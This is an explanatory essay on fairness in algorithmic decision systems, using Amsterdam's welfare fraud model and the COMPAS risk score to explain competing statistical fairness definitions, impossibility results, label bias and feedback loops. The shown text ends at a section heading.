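# Fairness, structural inequality and distortion of the truth in AI decision systems

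## How AI decision systems work and where unfairness can enter

An AI decision system is software that scores, ranks or describes people, together with the staff and procedures that act on its output. Some of this software follows rules that programmers wrote, and some learns its rules from records of past cases. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, banks to decide on loans, courts to judge the risk of releasing a defendant, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate.

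The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reports that statistical formulas have often beaten expert judgement in direct comparisons. It cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than manual underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. But automated systems can also reproduce human bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), written for the Council of Europe, describes a program that a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to sort applications, modelled on its past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it reproduced the selectors' existing bias, without adding any of its own.

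Critics of these systems make three complaints that are easy to confuse: the systems are unfair to the people they score, they widen existing inequalities, and they put false statements about people into records that institutions act on.

### One fraud score from start to finish

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is a useful case because the city tried hard to make it fair and then let outsiders examine it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the investigative newsroom's findings from eight months of tests. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

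Amsterdam's caseworkers already sent suspicious applications to an enforcement department, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city's first step was to set a goal of fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection and no bias against vulnerable groups. Unfairness can enter even at this step, because, as *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out, an organisation usually builds a model around its own incentives. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the whole idea. It wrote to the city in March 2022 that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications are fraudulent.

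Next the city needed a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It chose "investigation-worthy" and took its examples from 3,400 past investigations. A label like this is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and it can be less accurate for one group than for another. The city conceded that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly marked non-Dutch applicants more often, the model would have learned to repeat that error. Rotterdam's earlier fraud score had a more obvious labelling problem. Its "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, so someone who misread a form in a second language could be recorded as a fraud case.

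Smart Check used fifteen input features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. But the training data came from past investigations, so it did not include anyone the city had never investigated. More than half of the training cases were labelled worthy of investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. If the missing people come mostly from one group, or if a group is small, the model has few examples of its members and tends to make more mistakes about them.

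Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. A model that fits one set of patterns to everyone can still misjudge some people. The *Introduction* gives the example of software that detects fake accounts by looking for rare names. A rare name is suspicious in a culture where most people share a few names, but where unique names are common, a popular name is more likely to be fake. A model that learns mostly from one culture will misjudge names from the other.

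When the city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Its data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. Much of the gap disappeared in testing.

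A score affects an applicant only once somebody sets a threshold for acting on it. Amsterdam sent applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. A missed case costs the city money, while a wrong flag can mean a delayed payment, a demand for bank statements or an unannounced home visit for the applicant, so a threshold that suits the city's budget may be harsh on whichever group gets most of the wrong flags. The threshold was probably too low in the live pilot of mid-2023, since investigations mostly went up and the chance of finding something barely changed. A higher threshold would have fixed the volume of investigations, but not the unexpected reversal in which groups were wrongly flagged more often. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation for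 the reversal. The city shelved the project that November.

The software never rejected anyone by itself. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flag had merit, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit. Such safeguards fail if staff defer to the score. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that employees may lack the time or skill to do more than rubber-stamp a computer's advice, and that following it lets them avoid responsibility. Amsterdam gave its staff training and instructions to prevent this. Staff do not always defer to the score, however. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, workers with access to a risk score did not steer investigations towards the highest-scoring children, and outcomes improved anyway.

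The last stage is the chance to object. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her Dutch benefits because a neighbour who worked at the welfare office had logged visits from a male friend. She found out, went to court and won. Someone singled out by a score may never get to court. Rotterdam paused its score in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to another investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. If nobody contests an error, it stays in the records, and the next model may be trained on it.

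### Counting right and wrong predictions

Analysts sort cases into four cells to work out how often a score is wrong, and for whom. The counts below come from the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for Amsterdam's first model, scaled to 100 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: flagged, and worth investigating | 21 | 35 |
| False positive: flagged, but not worth investigating | 14 | 18 |
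| False negative: not flagged, though worth investigating | 26 | 24 |
| True negative: not flagged, and not worth investigating | 39 | 23 |

The remaining measures are ratios, calculated here from unrounded figures. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 47 percent for the Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the non-Dutch. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged, 26 percent for the Dutch and 44 percent for the non-Dutch. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are missed, 56 percent for the Dutch and 41 percent for the non-Dutch. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 60 percent for the Dutch and 67 percent for the non-Dutch.

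So non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position, even though flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city was guided by another measure, false positives as a share of the whole group (14 percent against 18), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When base rates differ between groups, equalising one of these rates generally makes another less equal, which is why formal definitions of fairness conflict. In Amsterdam, narrowing the gap in false positives widened the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had set out to correct. All of these rates depend on investigators' judgement of which cases deserved a look, so if that judgement was skewed, every number in the table is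 too.

### Disparity, unequal treatment and disparate impact

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Amsterdam's first model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. This disparity alone does not establish that anyone intended it or that it was wrong.

Unequal treatment, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means that group membership itself enters the decision or that somebody intends to disadvantage the group. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) divides it into formal and intentional kinds. Under disparate impact law, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The nearest European term for disparate impact is indirect discrimination.

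Rotterdam's fraud risk score had 315 inputs, including gender. Lighthouse Reports tested it for both disparity and unequal treatment. To measure disparity, it compared the scores of the actual men and women in the training data. To test for unequal treatment, it scored two copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female, so any remaining difference had to come from the gender field. Language skills were also inputs, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards risk selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. The justification for such selection matters, and Rotterdam's was weak because, by the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than picking people at random.

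Smart Check used no protected characteristic as an input, so the differences between groups in its results raise a question of disparate impact. The attempt to correct those differences, however, explicitly used nationality.

### Structural inequality

None of these terms quite covers disadvantage that many institutions produce together. To describe it, writers on algorithms often draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) begins with Sandy, a single mother who works in a suburban mall and must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Flats near her job cost too much, and the ones she can afford would mean a long bus journey to work, so she spends her savings on a car and settles for a small flat forty-five minutes' drive away. She then learns that the landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent,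 which she no longer has.

Nobody in the story breaks a rule or wishes Sandy harm, and an agent at the apartment-finding service even goes out of his way to help her. Young argues that a shortage of decent cheap housing is the predictable result of what lenders, developers, planners and home buyers normally do, so Sandy's trouble is neither her own fault nor just bad luck. Young calls this structural injustice, meaning harm that comes to people through processes in which many take part, often without being able to trace what their own part caused. Because a court would find no culprit, Young distinguishes liability from a "political responsibility" that individuals bear in relation to such processes, which depends on their connection, power, privilege and interest.

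Young admits that the lecture assumes Sandy's situation is unjust. A reader who doubts this can still accept the lecture's description, which is all the term "structural inequality" requires. The term refers to lasting group disadvantage that many institutions and practices produce together, even if no single actor intends it.

Algorithmic scores can easily become part of such a process. If education predicts job performance and richer families get better education, an accurate hiring model will rank richer candidates higher. If every employer uses such a model, the advantage passes to the next stage of life and the next generation. *A broader view of discrimination* uses this example because it contains no measurement error to fix. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) applies Young's point to chains of algorithmic decisions, which can generate injustice even when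 no single step is blameworthy.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test for whether it is unfair to rely on data that an unjust society produced. It contrasts a camera system that reports a crime in progress with a forecast based on historical crime patterns. The camera's report is evidence of the crime whatever the society's history, but the forecast's data have evidential value only in a world shaped by structural injustice. The contrast is persuasive for policing but seems to help less with the hiring example, since education would presumably predict skill in a just society too.

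### What "amplify" is measured against

The claim that algorithms amplify inequality means little without a baseline, and there are at least three candidates.

Computer scientists usually compare a model with its data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners, defines amplification as

Δ(model) − Δ(data),

the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labels. Amsterdam's table can supply the numbers. The labels put the two groups 12.7 percentage points apart and the first model's flags put them 18.5 points apart, so the model amplified the gap by 5.8 points. A result of zero would not have made the model fair. It would have meant only that the predictions were as biased as the labels, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) notes. The choice of formula matters as well: Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias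 Amplification*, showed that an influential earlier metric mixed up different kinds of amplification and failed to allow for how common each group was in the data.

Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city's first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so it reversed the caseworkers' disparity by nationality rather than amplifying it.

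The remaining baseline is the world before anyone used the system. The question here is whether the gap between groups in income, debt or employment grew more after the system was introduced than it would have without it. This is what most people mean when they say that AI widens inequality, and it cannot be answered from a table of predictions.

### Two claims about truth

Some critics say AI decision systems record falsehoods about people. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, warns of cases where an applicant no longer has too much money to qualify for benefits, but the municipality has not processed the change, so the algorithm uses a false figure. A system's flag is an estimate that a case deserves a look. It becomes a distortion of the truth when an institution treats it as a finding of fraud.

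Some critics make the opposite charge, that fairness adjustments falsify a model's outputs. They argue that if the data support a higher risk for one group, a model that engineers have altered to show equal risk misreports the world. Amsterdam's reweighting is the kind of step they have in mind. Whether they are right depends on how investigators produced the labels. Reweighting moved the scores away from the facts if investigators had judged everyone by the same standard, but it may have moved them closer if investigators had been quicker to condemn non-Western applicants. The labels alone are not enough to tell which happened. That would take an independent check, such as having investigators review a random sample of applications without knowing anyone's nationality. Some adjustments make no factual claim. Moving a threshold, for example, changes who gets a home visit but not the estimated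 risks.

### Kinds of evidence

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A proof or simulation shows what must or could happen under stated assumptions, but not whether a real city meets them. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the name on an application that researchers give to a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language), and shows whether that change affects the output under test conditions.

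A paired audit applies the same idea to real decision-makers. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a well-known American study in which employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50 percent more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés. The method isolates the reaction to a name, so it cannot detect disadvantage that shaped people's real résumés years earlier. The same chapter cautions against treating a pass on any single fairness test as proof of fairness.

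Audits of a deployed system's own data, such as the Amsterdam audit, measure who was flagged and how often wrongly, but errors in the labels make those results less reliable. To measure a system's effect, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns use of the system, or a natural experiment in which chance or a policy change creates a similar comparison. In a natural experiment, something else may have changed at the same time. Checks against the facts compare what a system wrote about a person with what happened. Official inquiries can reconstruct how a wrongful accusation came about and who knew of it, but governments generally open them after something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures occur.

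## Statistical definitions of fairness and the proof that they conflict

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts in many parts of the United States have used in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer questions about topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race, and the software rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 critics and defenders of the score argued publicly about whether it was biased, although both sides had their main figures right.

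### The COMPAS dispute

The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters kept the people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They ignored traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, and the reporters treated anything from 5 upwards as a flag. Their counts give these results:

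| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It had also rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants among people who were arrested again.

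Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a flag was correct about equally often for both races, as the bottom row of the table shows. Its *Response to ProPublica*, issued under its later brand, equivant, rejects the finding of racial bias outright. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova checked both claims on the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She found that people with the same score had roughly the same re-arrest rate whatever their race, as Northpointe's defenders maintained, and that the gap in error rates was real. The gap persisted at the higher threshold preferred by some critics, who had complained that ProPublica set its threshold too low.

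The percentages are best read as approximate because the data have flaws. ProPublica checked 400 records and found that almost 4 percent matched a score to the wrong person's history. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the two-year samples.

### Definitions that compare groups

In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is 1 if the person has the outcome being predicted and 0 if not, S is the score, and Ŷ is 1 if the system flags the person. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system flags a member of group a.

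Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS fails demographic parity by 24 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider demographic parity a poor test of fairness. A bank could pass by approving the best applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, a bank that knew exactly who would repay could not lend only to those people and still pass. Chouldechova accepts that demographic parity may suit hiring or university admissions, where the law sometimes calls for proportional selection, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

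Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people who turned out the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This amounts to equal false positive rates together with equal false negative rates, and a perfect predictor always passes. Equal opportunity is a looser version that protects only the people who merit the good decision. In lending, it means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. When Y = 1 is something bad, such as a new arrest, the people who merit the good decision are those with Y = 0, so equal opportunity becomes equality of false positive rates:

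P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Some later writers use the name for equal false negative rates, so it is worth checking which outcome an author has coded as 1.

Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by leaving the trained model unchanged and setting a separate threshold for each group. Where thresholds alone are not enough, they decide some people's outcomes by lottery. The method therefore uses group membership openly, as Amsterdam's reweighting did.

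Northpointe's defence relied on criteria that run in the other direction, from the prediction to what happened afterwards. Predictive parity holds when a flag is right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Calibration extends the idea to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every s

A stricter version also requires the probability of the outcome to equal the score, so that 30 percent of the people scored 0.3 have the outcome. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so only the looser version can apply to them.

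COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by gender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that fewer than half of the Broward County women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended at about the same rate as men who scored 5, so a judge who treated equal scores alike would have been too harsh on women. Wisconsin therefore uses gender-specific tools. Northpointe also had a separate test for women, but Broward County was not using it. The example is an argument against the simplest fairness rule, keeping protected characteristics out of the model.

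### Definitions that compare individuals

Group averages can match while the system treats particular people absurdly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. They write M for the system, Mx for the probabilities of each decision that M gives to person x, and d(x, y) for how different x and y are for the task at hand. With D measuring the distance between two sets of probabilities, individual fairness requires for every pair of people that

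D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70 percent chance of approval. With the simplest choice of D, the second must have a chance between 60 and 80 percent.

Finding d is the hard part, because someone has to decide how similar a nurse with an old default is to a student with no credit history. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. If the measure is prejudiced, the formula will carry that prejudice into the decisions.

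Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X is what the system observes about the person, U is the unobserved background factors, and the arrow means setting the group to a given value. An analyst first infers U from the facts about the person, then changes the group in a causal model and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction. Lighthouse Reports' gender-switching test in Rotterdam was simpler because it left the other inputs unchanged.

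Kusner's team illustrate the idea with car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, and that members of one race prefer red cars for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that race, even though its formula doesn't include race. If the insurer adds race to a simple linear model, the model can separate the preference for red linked to race from that linked to aggression, which removes the overcharge.

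Counterfactual fairness depends on having the right causal model, which the data cannot fully determine. Hardt's team proved that situations with different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics for group, prediction and outcome. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, but counterfactual fairness may not. For example, if prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work and some of those people default on loans as a result, lending decisions based on correct forecasts of default would still reflect that prejudice.

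### Chouldechova's identity

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right because of a piece of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Np of them have the outcome, and the system correctly flags the ones it does not miss:

true positives = Np × (1 − FNR)

where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

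false positives = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, divides this by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000, each with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent.

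| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in the other group, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of people with the outcome in each.

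The gap can be closed, but each way of doing so makes another measure worse. To lower Group 1's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping flags 60 percent reliable, the system must miss 74 percent of the people in Group 1 who have the outcome. Chouldechova calculates that the same approach in Broward County would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to around 70 percent. Alternatively, Group 2's false positive rate could rise to 40 percent. Both error rates would then match across the two groups, but only 39 percent of the flags in Group 2 would be right. Chouldechova thinks it may be best, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ between groups, for instance by setting a different threshold for each.

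The identity also helps explain the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. Combining the false negative rate and predictive value for white defendants with the base rate for Black defendants raises the false positive rate from 23 to 38 percent. The remaining rise to 45 percent, the rate for Black defendants, occurs because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, partly offset by the slightly greater reliability of its flags for Black defendants.

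The gap can cause harm even though it has an arithmetical explanation. If every flag added a year to a sentence, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people with no later arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, gender, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

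### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group with a score of v, a share v have the outcome.
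- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

A short proof shows why. Calibration makes the scores in a group of N people add up to the number who have the outcome, which is Np. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then

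Np = Np × x + N(1 − p) × y, and so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) must equal y/(1 − x) in both groups, so the base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y is 0, and prediction is perfect because everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

A second theorem in the paper shows that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on whether a computer produced the scores, so a panel of judges estimating probabilities would face the same conflict.

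Replacing calibration with a weaker condition can avoid the conflict. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define one such condition, called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties, and show that it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Whether Spanning is enough depends on the reasons for wanting calibration.

### Which criteria matter morally

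Failing to meet one of these criteria is not a moral dilemma if fairness does not require it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. In their example, a judge should detain a defendant when the expected benefit is at least as large as the cost. If detention costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is at least c/b. If b is four times c, the threshold is 25 percent, and fairness means applying that threshold to everyone.

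A false positive rate does not measure whether a judge has applied the same threshold to everyone. It averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the fairness of a standard depends on cases at the margin, which only just qualify, while error rates mostly reflect other cases. In the Broward County data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. A single threshold will generally give such groups different false positive rates. Equalising those rates would require a stricter threshold for white defendants, at about 17 percent risk, than for Black defendants, at about 31 percent.

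Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a system can equalise false positive rates by becoming less accurate. They deliberately made a risk score worse at distinguishing low-risk from high-risk Black defendants until the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants. By then the score predicted who would be arrested barely better than chance, and the Black defendants it selected for detention were unlucky rather than the riskiest. In another of their examples, police begin arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because its denominator, the number of defendants who are not arrested again, has grown, even though the policy has arguably harmed Black residents.

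Both examples seem decisive against using equal false positive rates alone as a target. The case for a single threshold is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this assumption can be false, for instance if detention does more social damage in one community than in another.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) takes the argument further with an example about coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In the first room, twelve people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In the second, ten people have 60 percent coins and ten have 40 percent coins. An algorithm reads each label, reports it as the person's score and predicts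 heads if it is above 50 percent.

The algorithm does not seem biased against either room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the predictive values are 75 and 60 percent. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, and the algorithm violates every one except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, likewise argues against treating unequal false positive rates as a measure of unfairness.

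The example also clarifies the exception for equal base rates in the theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors. When base rates are equal, some score meets all three conditions, as giving everybody 50 percent does here, but the most accurate score may still fail them.

Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, has a history of oppression behind it and influences the features that a model uses. He says that a violated criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, and that an algorithm can be fair even when the society around it, or the way officials use its predictions, is unfair. In that case the remedy may be to change the law or the threshold rather than the predictions.

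*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) replies that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The difference between the two cases seems important, because a coin's label states that coin's own chance, whereas a defendant's risk score is inferred from what happened to other people who looked similar in the data. Someone can reasonably object to bearing more of the errors that this kind of inference produces. The objection does not restore equal error rates as a general requirement, but it does weaken the argument from the coin example to court decisions.

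Calibration is clearly not sufficient for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants because they live in poorer areas. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary either. People do not usually think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and it is unclear why software should have to meet a different standard.

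The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes the best case for paying attention to errors. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. With the Broward County rates, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. COMPAS in effect erred towards caution with Black defendants and leniency with white ones.

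Hellman argues that an unequal ratio is an important reason to suspect unfairness, not that it is unfair in itself. Her claim is consistent with the coin example, where the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other although nobody has done anything wrong. It also suggests that an unexplained gap in error rates is a good reason to examine the labels, inputs and thresholds. More accurate predictions would reduce the problem she describes, but forcing the error rates to match usually makes predictions less accurate.

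Those who favor balanced error rates and those who favor predictive parity may be concerned with different kinds of unfairness. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, balanced error rates are equivalent to freedom from envy between individuals, while predictive parity is equivalent to freedom from prejudice. A system may not be able to provide both.

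*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that audits of small groups often report violations that are only noise, while fixed cut-offs can miss real gaps in larger groups. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size and show when a group is too small to judge. A model can also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and the overall figures look equal. Ferrara tests for this by checking whether a second model can predict people's group using only how much each feature contributed to each decision. If it can, the first model is treating the groups differently.

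The same cancelling can happen across overlapping groups. Suppose a system wrongly flags 30 percent of innocent Black men and white women, and 10 percent of innocent Black women and white men. If each of the four groups has the same number of innocent people, the false positive rate is 20 percent for both races and both genders. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, objects to the whole approach of defining fairness statistically. He argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

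### Criteria computed on a false label

Every group criterion in this debate except demographic parity uses the recorded outcome Y. In Broward County, Y was a new arrest, which is not the same as a new offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the error rate in Y differs between the groups.

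Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, one heavily policed and one lightly policed, and 400 people in each group reoffend. In the heavily policed group, officers arrest 300 of the reoffenders and 60 innocent people. In the lightly policed group, they arrest 160 reoffenders and 10 innocent people. A model that predicts arrests perfectly flags 360 people in the first group and 170 in the second, and makes no errors when measured against the arrest records. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration together, which the theorem permits when prediction is perfect.

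Judged by what people actually did, the same model wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent people in the heavily policed group and under 2 percent in the other group. It misses 25 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 percent in the second. A widely used American health-care algorithm had a similar defect because it predicted patients' medical costs instead of their need for care.

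A false label can also make an accurate system look biased. A model that predicted offending perfectly would flag 400 people in each group. An auditor with only the arrest records would calculate a false positive rate of 16 percent in the heavily policed group and 29 percent in the lightly policed one. The auditor might then order a correction that made the flags less accurate.

Kusner and colleagues use an example of policing to argue that the equal opportunity criterion cannot correct labels produced by unequal enforcement. They would include the difference in enforcement in their causal model, which helps only if the modeller knows how large the difference is. Corbett-Davies and Goel say the problem has no easy solution. They note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime because researchers believe records of those arrests are less distorted than records of arrests for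 minor offences.

People can still object to a label that is wrong equally often for every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones. The group criteria address only comparative complaints. A court that detains an innocent person because of a mistaken arrest record wrongs that person, whether or not this happens equally often to people of another race.

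## Models of how decision systems could widen inequality

A mistaken arrest record does more damage if it also influences where police patrol next, because the new patrols may produce more records from the same place. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

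| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The data used for retraining | Police record crime where a model sent them |
| Outcome | The event being predicted | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | A default lowers a credit score |
| Individual | The person's real abilities or circumstances | Students study harder to meet a published admission rule |
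| Sampling | Who comes forward to be assessed | A group with low admission rates stops applying |

Several feedback loops can run at once, and they do not always widen a gap. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommendation system initially underestimated one group's interest in a video, but the error faded as the system recorded what people clicked on.

Most results about these loops are proofs or simulations. Researchers have done more empirical work on another mechanism, in which many institutions use similar models and reject the same people.

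### Policing on recorded crime

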